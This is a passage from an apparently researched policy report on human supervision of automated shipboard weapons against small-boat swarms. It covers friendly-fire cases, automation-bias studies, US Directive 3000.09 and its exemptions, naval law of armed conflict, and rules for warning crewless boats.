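A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault affected ships "across the board", not only the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting this and other Aegis problems.

The fault was especially dangerous because a friendly aircraft that the equipment fails to recognise looks the same as one that hasn't replied. A crew needs to know whether the equipment is working before it can judge what a missing reply means. The same applies on a ship whose AIS receiver has failed unnoticed.

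### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to a CENTCOM statement published by The Aviationist (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

How it happened is less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. CENTCOM would not comment on this while its investigation was open. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes reports that a single fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

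Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the case to warn about AI in weapons. No established facts about the incident support that connection. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the mistake had little to do with supervising an automated defence, though it would show how easily people misidentify friendly aircraft when drones are around.

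### Two people who held back

In 1988 the frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged that the contact was no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, his crew detected no radar emissions from it, and he did not think an F-14 had much ability to attack ships. Earlier flights had also proved harmless. Two of his sailors concluded that it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

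This is useful evidence that people could interpret the same contact correctly under pressure. But the captain of the Sides had an easier decision, because the airliner was not heading straight for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. His judgement also didn't prevent the deaths. He turned his attention to another aircraft, and about a minute later the Vincennes fired.

A better-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer who was on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) gives him as an example of a human in the loop. Petrov reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, and the warning system didn't have that kind of background knowledge. But his case is only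 loosely comparable to a ship's, because he was assessing a warning and had no weapon to fire, and because an officer facing eight boats couldn't dismiss them as too few for a real attack.

### What experiments have found

After the Vincennes incident, General Crist suggested that the Navy test how stress affects crews in modern warships and include measures of human performance in its battle simulations. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Navy study of stress was likely to begin soon. The Navy did set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which worked on displays and team training. Fogarty's findings suggest testing such work by giving a crew correct data and a false expectation, then measuring how long they take to notice the conflict.

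Most later research has dealt with the opposite problem, in which the machine gives bad advice. Besides automation bias, people can show algorithm aversion, which makes them distrust a machine too soon. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) consider both biases in *What is Human in Judgment?* and compare the US Military Academy with the general public. A crew with algorithm aversion might ignore a correct warning about a boat, so reducing one bias by encouraging the other would not help.

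Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how the two biases depend on what people know about AI. They registered their hypotheses and then asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify objects with help from a human or an AI adviser, described as either highly competent or less so.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. How hard the task was and how the adviser was described also affected people's reliance.

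The middle of that curve should worry a navy, because a short course on a new classifier might teach operators just enough to trust it too much. The finding may not apply to them, however, since it concerns general knowledge of AI rather than training on one system, and the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake.

The amount of automation bias a study finds seems to depend heavily on its participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of people working with AI advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Participants in five of the nine came from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and worked on problems they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of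 the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, and they found much weaker bias than the rest.

This is encouraging, since naval operators are specialists with every reason to care about the answer, but the Patriot and Gettysburg crews were specialists too. One likely explanation is that accidents are extreme cases, in which tired people have seconds to decide and fear for their lives. Another is that experts in a study know they are being tested and expect some of the advice to be wrong, whereas an operator may see hundreds of correct classifications before the first serious error. The survey also found that bias may be stronger when people have to predict what will happen, because prediction is harder, and judging whether a boat will attack is a prediction.

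Researchers could test whether a system's early mistakes keep its supervisors alert. *Bias in the loop*, a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, varied the quality of the first three suggestions, among other things. A navy could run a similar test in a simulator by giving some crews a classifier that makes an obvious mistake on the first day, and other crews one that makes its first mistake only after a week. If early mistakes do keep crews alert, training should include them.

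Supervising a reliable machine can also erode the skills people need when it fails. CSET describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft while numerous alarms sounded. Good automation had made such situations rare, so pilots had little practice handling them. An operator who has watched a classifier sort harbour traffic correctly for months could be similarly out of practice at judging boats by eye.

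### How the Army and Navy have used similar machines

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities, but the services that use them have developed different habits for operating them. Each system can identify contacts, rank threats and, in its most automatic mode, fire unless an operator stops it.

The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, mainly because ballistic missiles leave so little time. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify each air contact on Aegis, and they could still do this by hand when the system was in an automatic mode. Navy training also stressed that equipment could fail and that the people on watch were responsible. CSET concludes that the Army's arrangements favoured the machine's decision and the Navy's favoured the human one, and that neither approach could rule out disaster.

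This is a helpful way to think about supervision because it shows that the mode set on the control panel only partly determines who decides. It is weak evidence about which approach is safer, because it is based on a few accidents and the two systems faced different threats. CSET also gets one detail of the Vincennes case wrong. It credits Aegis with identifying the airliner as civilian, but Crowe explained that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis showed the crew that the aircraft was climbing, and they had to work out what it was.

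The Gettysburg case further complicates the contrast. The Navy supposedly taught its sailors to doubt automated systems, yet investigators criticised the crew of this Aegis ship for trusting the technology too much. The Navy's scepticism may have faded since 1988, or it may never have been as strong aboard ships as in the manuals.

One of those manuals, a 1991 Navy training text quoted by CSET, also contains an instruction that could mislead even a careful crew: if time is short and sailors can't get the right identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This would be disastrous for small boats in a strait, almost none of which could give the right signal, though it may make sense for an aircraft in mid-ocean.

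### Has air defence already reduced human control?

Bode and Watts go further than CSET, arguing in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automation in air defence have gradually reduced what people contribute to decisions about using force. They base this on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and on well-known failures, including Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Each step towards automation may have been sensible in itself, but together they have changed what armed forces regard as adequate control. Bode and Watts call the result a problematic precedent for newer weapons.

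In the Patriot cases, a person confirmed the engagement, as the procedure required, but added little to what the software had already concluded. If governments cite such systems as proof that human control works, they are counting the person's presence and ignoring what that person could contribute. A navy could easily make the same mistake with boats. If it has long let its close-in guns fire automatically at missiles, it might extend that practice to small craft without asking whether the original reasons still apply.

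The argument has two weaknesses. First, the Vincennes had plenty of human control. The captain made his own decision, a room full of people interpreted the data, and the people were the main source of the error. More human involvement would not obviously have helped, though one person checking the altitude might have. Second, the reduction in human control is not inevitable. After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control because it expected future conflicts to be even more complicated. Armed forces can reverse the trend if they decide that the mistakes are too serious.

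Bode and Watts are right that there is a trend towards less human control, but not every automated step makes supervision worse. Automating the tracking of 40 contacts gives a person more time to think about the nine that matter. Less control becomes a problem when the person is still responsible but no longer has the time or information to disagree with the system.

### The errors that nobody counts

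Accidents are a poor guide to how often supervisors succeed, because successes leave less evidence than failures. A missile that hits an airliner leaves wreckage, and governments demand an explanation, but when an operator sees a fisherman in a flagged boat and presses "no", the only record may be a line in a log. Suppose the public knows of five wrong engagements. If supervisors catch half of a machine's errors, it made ten, and if they catch 99 per cent, it made 500. The public would see the same five accidents in both cases, although the supervisors performed far better in the second.

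No navy publishes how often its operators refuse a recommended engagement, or how many wrong engagements occur per hour of automatic operation. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, was an unusually bad system or a fairly good one operating in very crowded skies.

Nearly all the detailed cases also concern aircraft. An airliner has a flight plan, an assigned altitude and a transponder, yet the Vincennes crew still misidentified Flight 655. A fishing boat usually has none of these, but it moves at a small fraction of an airliner's speed, and a ship's crew can often see it through a camera, whereas Rogers could not see Flight 655. It is hard to say whether the missing information matters more than the lower speed and the camera view.

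Even a record with no wrong engagements would be limited evidence that an automated defence is safe. If a ship ran its defences in automatic mode for 1,000 hours without a wrong engagement, an analyst could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below about three per 1,000 hours, or roughly one every two weeks of continuous use. If the ship had spent most of those hours in the open ocean, that figure would also be of little use for predicting the rate in a strait full of fishing boats.

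## What the rules allow and require

No treaty deals specifically with automatic weapons on ships. A navy that lets a machine fire at small boats must follow its own government's policy on such weapons and the much older law on what armed forces may attack. American policy is unusual in explicitly mentioning mass attacks in one of its exemptions.

### The American exemption

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, defines semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. It normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and again before the forces begin to use it. It exempts an operator-supervised weapon from this review if the weapon's purpose is to engage "materiel targets" in "local defense" of an occupied base or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

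The supervision condition concerns the weapon's design, which must allow operators to intervene. A weapon that has a working stop button but that nobody is watching might satisfy the condition's literal wording, though it would fit badly with the rest of the directive.

"Materiel" means equipment rather than people. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition, which covers everything a force needs to equip and support military activities, and would include boats.

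The directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation", and a weapon has to be meant for only one of these two kinds of attack. In the running example, two weapons can complete 18 engagements after eight boats are noticed at 4 kilometres, so the boats do not saturate them. But one reviewer can approve only six engagements in the time available, so the boats do saturate a defence in which a person approves every shot. The more human review a ship starts with, the easier it is to call an attack a saturation attack and claim the exemption. This result is odd, but it follows from navies' original reason for wanting automatic fire.

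The exemption depends on how the Department intends to use a weapon. Officials must record their judgement on this before development and again before the weapon enters service, and a later mistaken shot at a fishing boat does not cancel the exemption. However, the directive forbids regional commanders of American forces to use a weapon outside these limits without specific approval. A captain who left a gun in automatic mode all day, for lone boats that a person had ample time to examine, would arguably be using it outside these limits.

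### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original directive of November 2012 already had an exemption for ships under mass attack, but a narrower one.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any, except "selecting humans as targets" | Materiel targets |
| Defence of crewed ships | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of bases | Static defence of manned installations | Also by weapons elsewhere on a network |
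| Defence of unmanned vessels | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft loses its link | It must not choose new targets | No specific rule |

"Networked" defence means that the weapon and the people it protects can be in different places. In 2012, the rules required a gun to be on the ship it was defending.

The clause on unmanned vessels is looser than the one on crewed ships. It still requires an operator-supervised weapon and materiel targets, but it doesn't mention local defence or require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. On paper, a navy has more freedom to defend an unmanned boat automatically than to defend a destroyer with 300 people aboard. The drafters may have reasoned that nobody aboard an unmanned boat can notice a threat, but that doesn't explain why the weapon should be exempt from senior review when the attack is slow and small.

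A separate exemption from review covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers, even if no operator supervises them. This fits the idea that a navy can give software more freedom where someone can undo its mistakes, provided the jamming doesn't cause irreversible harm, such as by making a ferry run aground.

Breaking Defense found that the rewrite expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the rewrite, told the publication that it was "not a major policy change". That is fair for most weapons, but the change is bigger than he suggests for a navy that wants armed guard boats and ships that defend one another.

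### What an exempt weapon still has to satisfy

An exempt weapon does not need one senior Pentagon review, but the directive's other requirements still apply. The armed services must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Their lawyers must review it for consistency with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. Operators need training, and anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

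Once the weapon is in use, the military service that owns it has to watch for changes in its software or surroundings that call for more tests. If a gun's automatic mode has proved effective against missiles in the open ocean and a navy then wants to use it against boats in a strait, the surroundings seem clearly to have changed.

The weapon must also complete its engagements within the period and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it has to stop or request operator input before continuing. The 2012 text mentioned only the period, and adding the area is an improvement for prior authorisation in confined waters.

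However, the exemption means that senior reviewers do not check whether a ship's gun poses risks to fishing boats, ferries and yachts. For weapons that are not exempt, they must verify before approving development that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets", a requirement that the 2012 text did not have. This may be the most important check for a gun used in a busy strait.

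The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing, which is sensible, since the defence must sometimes fire to protect anyone. But it gives no acceptable number of mistakes against which to judge the classifier in the running example, which flags at least one harmless boat in 81 per cent of attacks.

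Above all, the directive requires the design of every weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. Even people in the Pentagon have misread this phrase. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against aerial drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". In 2026 a Defense Department official similarly told reporters that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

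The text explains how the Department may approve weapons that choose and engage targets by themselves, so it doesn't support the claim that a person is "always in the loop". A person must exercise judgement at some point, but that can be an officer's decision to switch on automatic fire for ten minutes. People who hear "always in the loop" will probably imagine someone approving each shot.

### Where the wording runs out

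If seven of the eight attacking boats are empty and the eighth has a crew of two, the weapon probably stays within the exemption, because a boat is materiel whether or not anyone is steering it. Any other reading would be awkward, since automatic air defences have always been able to engage crewed aircraft. A weapon that looked for people and aimed at the helmsman would fall outside it, because its target would be a person. The directive therefore limits what the weapon looks for, which does little to protect the two people on board. The law of war allows the ship to fire on them if they are attackers, but if they are fishermen who have strayed into the group, their safety depends on good identification or an alert supervisor.

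Suppose a warship is defending a merchant ship 8 kilometres away. The 2012 text clearly did not exempt this, since the weapon was not on board the ship it protected. The 2023 text may exempt it, because a crewed merchant ship could count as a platform "with onboard personnel". But it is uncertain whether the drafters meant "personnel" to include foreign civilian sailors, or whether 8 kilometres is still "local". Navies need an answer because so many merchant ships were hit in the Strait of Hormuz in November 2026.

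In this case, identifying the target is harder than settling the legal question. From the warship, the camera assumed earlier would show a Magura-sized boat beside the merchant ship as only about two and a half pixels long, and a pilot boat or tug would often have good reason to be there too. Before relying on the wider reading, a navy should want a camera much closer to the merchant ship, on a helicopter or on the ship itself.

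Armed guard boats raise a harder problem. Suppose an unmanned guard boat, 10 kilometres from the ship it protects, fires at an approaching craft. If its owner calls this networked defence of a crewed ship, the defence must be local and directed against a time-critical or saturation attack. If the owner instead says that the guard boat was defending itself or the guard boat next to it, neither condition applies, although the gun, the target and the risk to fishing boats are the same.

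A guard boat sent out to meet unknown vessels will often get close enough that it is arguably under threat. The better reading is that the clause on unmanned vessels covers guns whose main purpose is to protect the craft that carries them, and that a guard force for a crewed ship has to meet the stricter conditions. This distinction is not in the text, and the flow chart that the Department added in 2023 tests only whether the weapon defends unmanned vessels.

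### Human Rights Watch and the reply

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considered both versions of the directive inadequate. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, it objected that the policy manages the development of these weapons when a government should prevent the dangerous ones, and that officials can waive the senior review. It wants the law to require "meaningful human control", and regards "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a weak substitute because the Pentagon can decide for itself what is appropriate.

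The American government had already answered the last point in a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, arguing that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and every situation. Horowitz, who was not responding to Human Rights Watch, said that the 2023 directive prohibits no particular weapon and instead "lays out requirements". Human Rights Watch would presumably agree with that description, but it objects to the directive for that reason.

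The American argument for a flexible standard is fairly strong for ship defence, because ten seconds' warning of a missile and four minutes' warning of a boat call for different kinds of supervision. A rule that required the same supervision for both would be either useless or dangerous. Someone still has to specify what the standard means in a given case. The Pentagon could do this, for example by requiring that an operator see a picture of each boat before a gun fires whenever time allows, but it has published nothing that specific.

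The complaint about waivers is also partly justified. The 2012 rules let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in urgent cases, except for its legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception. Another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct a legal review, so the practical difference may be small, but the exception would have been easy to keep.

### A year of rewriting

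The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may stay secret.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction of policy. It calls for fewer obstacles to military AI and for systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto would meet that definition, but switching off a gun after it had sunk a boat by mistake might also meet it. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it does not require the Pentagon to drop it.

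The 2012 version of the directive already required the Pentagon to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it says the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is still a good idea, though Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy in this field could be out of date after six months.

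Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more worried about haste. In a letter to the defense secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

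In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an engagement, and take manual control if the weapon failed. They would also have to receive enough data to monitor it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

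For ship defence, the records and the repository would be the most valuable parts of the draft. Navies publish no figures on how often supervisors stop a wrong engagement, which is the kind of event that counts as a near miss. If the repository counted each time an operator refused to fire on a fishing boat the system had flagged, the Navy and Congress could judge whether a veto works. The rest of the draft is less of an advance. It would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law but, as NOTUS points out, would not explain what that judgement would look like. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget, according to Liang, the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

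The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it more discretion. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents. The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. It was still a bill at that date. It includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small aerial drones, but places it among the Army's programmes, not the Navy's. It is unclear whether the text keeps the Senate committee's rules on supervision and records.

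The Pentagon has been pressing its staff to move faster against aerial drones. In a memo of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). These included delays in safety reviews, radio-frequency permits and software approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

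The memo covers permission to buy, install and use equipment. It doesn't change who decides to fire, and Vincent's account of it mentions no boats. Legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The memo's effect on safety is likely to be indirect. If a reviewer refuses a system because it confuses light aircraft with drones, that refusal is now recorded as a risk. Unless somebody records the risk of approving the system just as visibly, the reviewer has a reason to approve it. This is like moving a classifier's threshold, and the Pentagon will probably get fewer misses and more false alarms. That trade-off may well be right for an air base under nightly surveillance by drones, but it would be a poor model for ships' guns in a strait.

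### The law of armed conflict at sea

A government can rewrite its own policy but can't change international law by itself. The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, applies once states are fighting, as the United States and Iran have been since February 2026. In peacetime, firing on a boat has to be justified as self-defence.

Much of the law on fighting at sea is custom. The most detailed treaty on protecting civilians from attack is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but it leaves most of the rules on ship-to-ship fighting unchanged, and neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it. Naval lawyers therefore often turn to the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, in which experts set out what they understood the rules to be. The manual is not binding, but much of it reflects accepted custom.

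Distinction is the most basic of these rules. Forces may attack military objectives, such as an explosive boat, but must not attack civilians or civilian vessels. Small coastal fishing boats have long had special protection. In 1900 the US Supreme Court held in the *Paquete Habana* case that the US Navy had unlawfully captured two Cuban fishing boats. A Hague convention of 1907 exempts such boats from capture unless they take part in hostilities, and forbids governments to use them for military purposes while keeping their peaceful appearance.

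An attacker who hides explosives in a fishing boat breaks that rule and makes the boat a lawful target. Every other fishing boat in the area keeps its protection, and the disguise does not make it lawful to attack one by mistake, even though it makes such mistakes more likely.

Under the manual, a protected boat should identify itself when asked and move out of the way when ordered. If it doesn't comply, the ship may attack only if it can't divert or capture the boat, has no other way to control it, and can reasonably take it for a military objective. The attack must also be proportionate. These conditions are hard for software to check. A fisherman with a broken radio and a fouled propeller couldn't answer or move, and a classifier might well treat both as signs of a threat.

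The manual says to presume, in case of doubt, that a protected vessel is not helping the enemy. The Pentagon adopted a broadly similar presumption in its law-of-war manual in 2023. Such a presumption is almost the reverse of the instructions in force in 1988, which treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. They must also call off an attack once it becomes clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive. What is feasible, and therefore what the law requires, depends on the time available. In the running example, the system could spread nine engagements over four minutes, which would let a person look at each boat before a gun fired. If the ship can still stop the attackers that way, looking is feasible and the law appears to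 require it. If the crew first notices the boats at 2 kilometres, looking probably isn't feasible, and the officer will have to rely more heavily on the machine. A navy that bought no camera, or put too few people on watch, would have a weaker excuse for not looking, because it planned the defence in advance.

Proportionality concerns the expected harm to civilians from an attack on a genuine military target, which is a separate issue from misidentifying the target. Suppose an explosive boat passes close to a ferry with 200 passengers. Firing is unlawful if the expected harm to the passengers would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which here includes saving the ship and its crew. A commander who watches the ferry can wait for it to move clear or choose another weapon. An officer who authorised automatic fire ten minutes earlier had to judge proportionality before the ferry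 appeared. Software could hold fire whenever a known passenger vessel was near the target. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would apply a fixed rule instead of making the comparison the law requires.

### People in the water

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 binds both the United States and Iran. It requires that after each engagement the parties take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Forces also must not attack shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting.

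A destroyer in the middle of a saturation attack can't stop to lower a boat, and the rule requires only what is "possible". Its crew can still note the position, tell other vessels and send a helicopter later. An unmanned guard boat can do even less because it has nobody aboard to pull a swimmer out of the water. Whoever sends it out should plan for another vessel to follow.

Automatic fire creates two problems. A boat that has lost its engine and is drifting towards the ship with its crew in the water beside it may look on radar like an attack still under way, although a person with a camera can see that the attack is over. And if a gun sinks a boat while nobody is watching that part of the sea, nobody may know that there are people to rescue. Under veto or approval, at least one person should have looked at the boat.

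### The Red Cross proposal and two other governments

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in 2021 that the existing law of armed conflict is not enough for autonomous weapons. It proposed banning those whose effects a user can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kind of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

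The position allows a good deal of ship defence. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles in the open ocean, for a short time and with an operator watching, would meet every limit, but one that fires at small boats in a strait would conflict with two of them.

The ICRC suggests limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A purpose-built attack boat qualifies, but a fishing boat full of explosives is military only because of how it is being used, which a system that recognises types of boat can't detect. The ICRC also suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, which would exclude nearly all confined waters. Taken literally, this would make a ship depend on human approval to fire in the places where boats are most likely to attack it in numbers. Requiring approval is tolerable when the crew has four minutes' warning, but hard to justify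 when it has 49 seconds. A compromise would be to allow automatic fire inside an area that civilian vessels have had adequate warning to leave, though a strait may not have room for such an area.

The British government's position is closer to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be real-time supervision or setting a weapon's limits beforehand. Britain would therefore accept both veto and prior authorisation, depending on the circumstances. The term "context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate".

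In 2022 China told the UN talks that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and listed five characteristics of them: they are lethal, they work without any human control through the whole task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn and expand their own abilities. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. A ship's gun with a stop button would then not count as unacceptable, even if the operator had no time to press it. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up any defence its navy is likely to want.

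### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

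States missed that goal, but on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and states left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

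The result matters to navies mainly because of the limits that negotiators have already discussed. A working draft from 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. An officer chooses these limits when authorising automatic fire in advance, so most navies could probably accept such wording for their close-in guns. Negotiators will find it harder to agree on how long an authorisation may last and whether it may cover water that fishing boats are using. Because they decide by consensus, their answers to both questions are quite likely to be vague.

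Even a strict treaty would bind only the governments that joined it. The Houthis could not join because they are not a recognised government, but a ship defending itself against them would still have a duty to spare the fishing boats around it.

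## Hostile intent and escalation when no one is on board

In peacetime, a warship's captain may fire at a boat only in self-defence. The captain usually has to judge a person's intent before that person has used any force, and with small unmanned craft that person is not on board.

### When a captain may fire first

Under the standing rules of engagement of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, every unit commander has a right and an obligation to defend the unit against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is a use of force, such as a shot or a deliberate ramming. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which the commander has to infer from behaviour. This is unit self-defence, and it covers the ship and friendly units nearby. Striking the port the boats came from is a matter of national self-defence, which governments normally decide on themselves.

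Countries apply the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" differently. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) notes that some governments associate them with accomplishing a mission rather than with self-defence. Two ships from different countries in the same escort group may therefore have different permission to fire at the same boat.

A U.S. Marine Corps handbook on naval law (2022), shared with the Navy and Coast Guard, lists small boats, jet skis, swimmers and unmanned systems among the contacts whose intent is often very hard to establish near a busy coast. Commanders may announce a warning zone around their ships and ask anyone entering it to state their intentions. But other vessels don't have to stay out, and a ship may not use force against one merely because it entered the zone.

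That restricts prior authorisation in peacetime. An officer who sets a gun to fire at any unmanned boat within 3 kilometres is treating entry into the area as proof of hostile intent, which the handbook rules out. The officer would have to specify, before seeing any of the boats, some further behaviour that counts as a threat. In wartime a navy may attack identified enemy boats without waiting for a threat, so hostile intent matters mostly for unidentified contacts.

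Any intent behind an empty boat's movements also belongs to the person steering it or to whoever programmed it, perhaps hours earlier and before their government changed its mind.

### Warning a boat that has no crew

Navies usually try to settle doubts about a boat's intent in steps. The ship's crew hails the boat by radio, signals with lights, a horn or flares, fires a warning shot, fires to disable the engine or steering, and finally destroys the boat. A captain who has no time may skip steps. Cole and colleagues list warnings, warning shots and disabling fire under separate rules, so a government can permit one and withhold another.

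Each step of escalation gives a harmless boat a chance to leave and also tests whether an approaching boat is hostile. The U.S. Navy's *Master At Arms*, a training manual for its security force, treats warning shots partly as a way to determine an approaching vessel's intent. These tests work only if someone on board can hear the warning, be afraid and steer away.

| Step | What it relies on | Explosive boat with no crew | Fishing boat |
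|---|---|---|---|
| Radio call | Someone listening | Usually silence | A reply or a turn, if the radio works |
| Lights, horn, flares | Someone looking or listening | Little effect | Often a turn |
| Warning shot | Fear | No fear, though a distant operator may see the splash | Usually stops or turns, but the crew may panic |
| Disabling fire | Damage to the boat | Can stop it, but the explosives remain | Can stop it, and may kill someone |

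Disabling fire is the only escalation step that acts on the boat itself, so it alone keeps its full effect when no one is on board. A remote operator might see or hear the earlier warnings, but is somewhere safe and has little to fear from a warning shot.

The warnings are still worth giving because they can make fishermen turn away. In the running example, the classifier flags an average of 7.6 attackers and 1.6 harmless boats. Suppose that four out of five harmless boats turn away when warned and that no attacker does. The average number of harmless boats still under suspicion then falls from 1.6 to about 0.3, and the share of flagged boats that are harmless falls from 17 per cent to 4 per cent. In the quieter setting of 1,000 contacts with one attacker, the same warning removes about 40 of the 50 false alarms. But roughly nine in ten of the flagged boats that keep coming are still harmless,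 so failure to respond is poor grounds for firing when attackers are rare.

A boat that turns away no longer threatens the ship, whatever its purpose was. One that keeps coming may be an attacker, a fishing boat with a broken radio or a harbour authority's survey craft with nobody aboard. The survey craft will fail every test that depends on a crew. If half of the flagged harmless boats were unmanned, the share of wrong flags after the warning would be about 11 per cent instead of 4. That share will tend to rise as civilian unmanned craft become more common.

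Warnings also take time. One radio call can reach every boat in the area, but a warning shot warns only one boat. If a warning shot takes as long as an engagement, nine warning shots take up the time for nine of the ship's 32 engagements.

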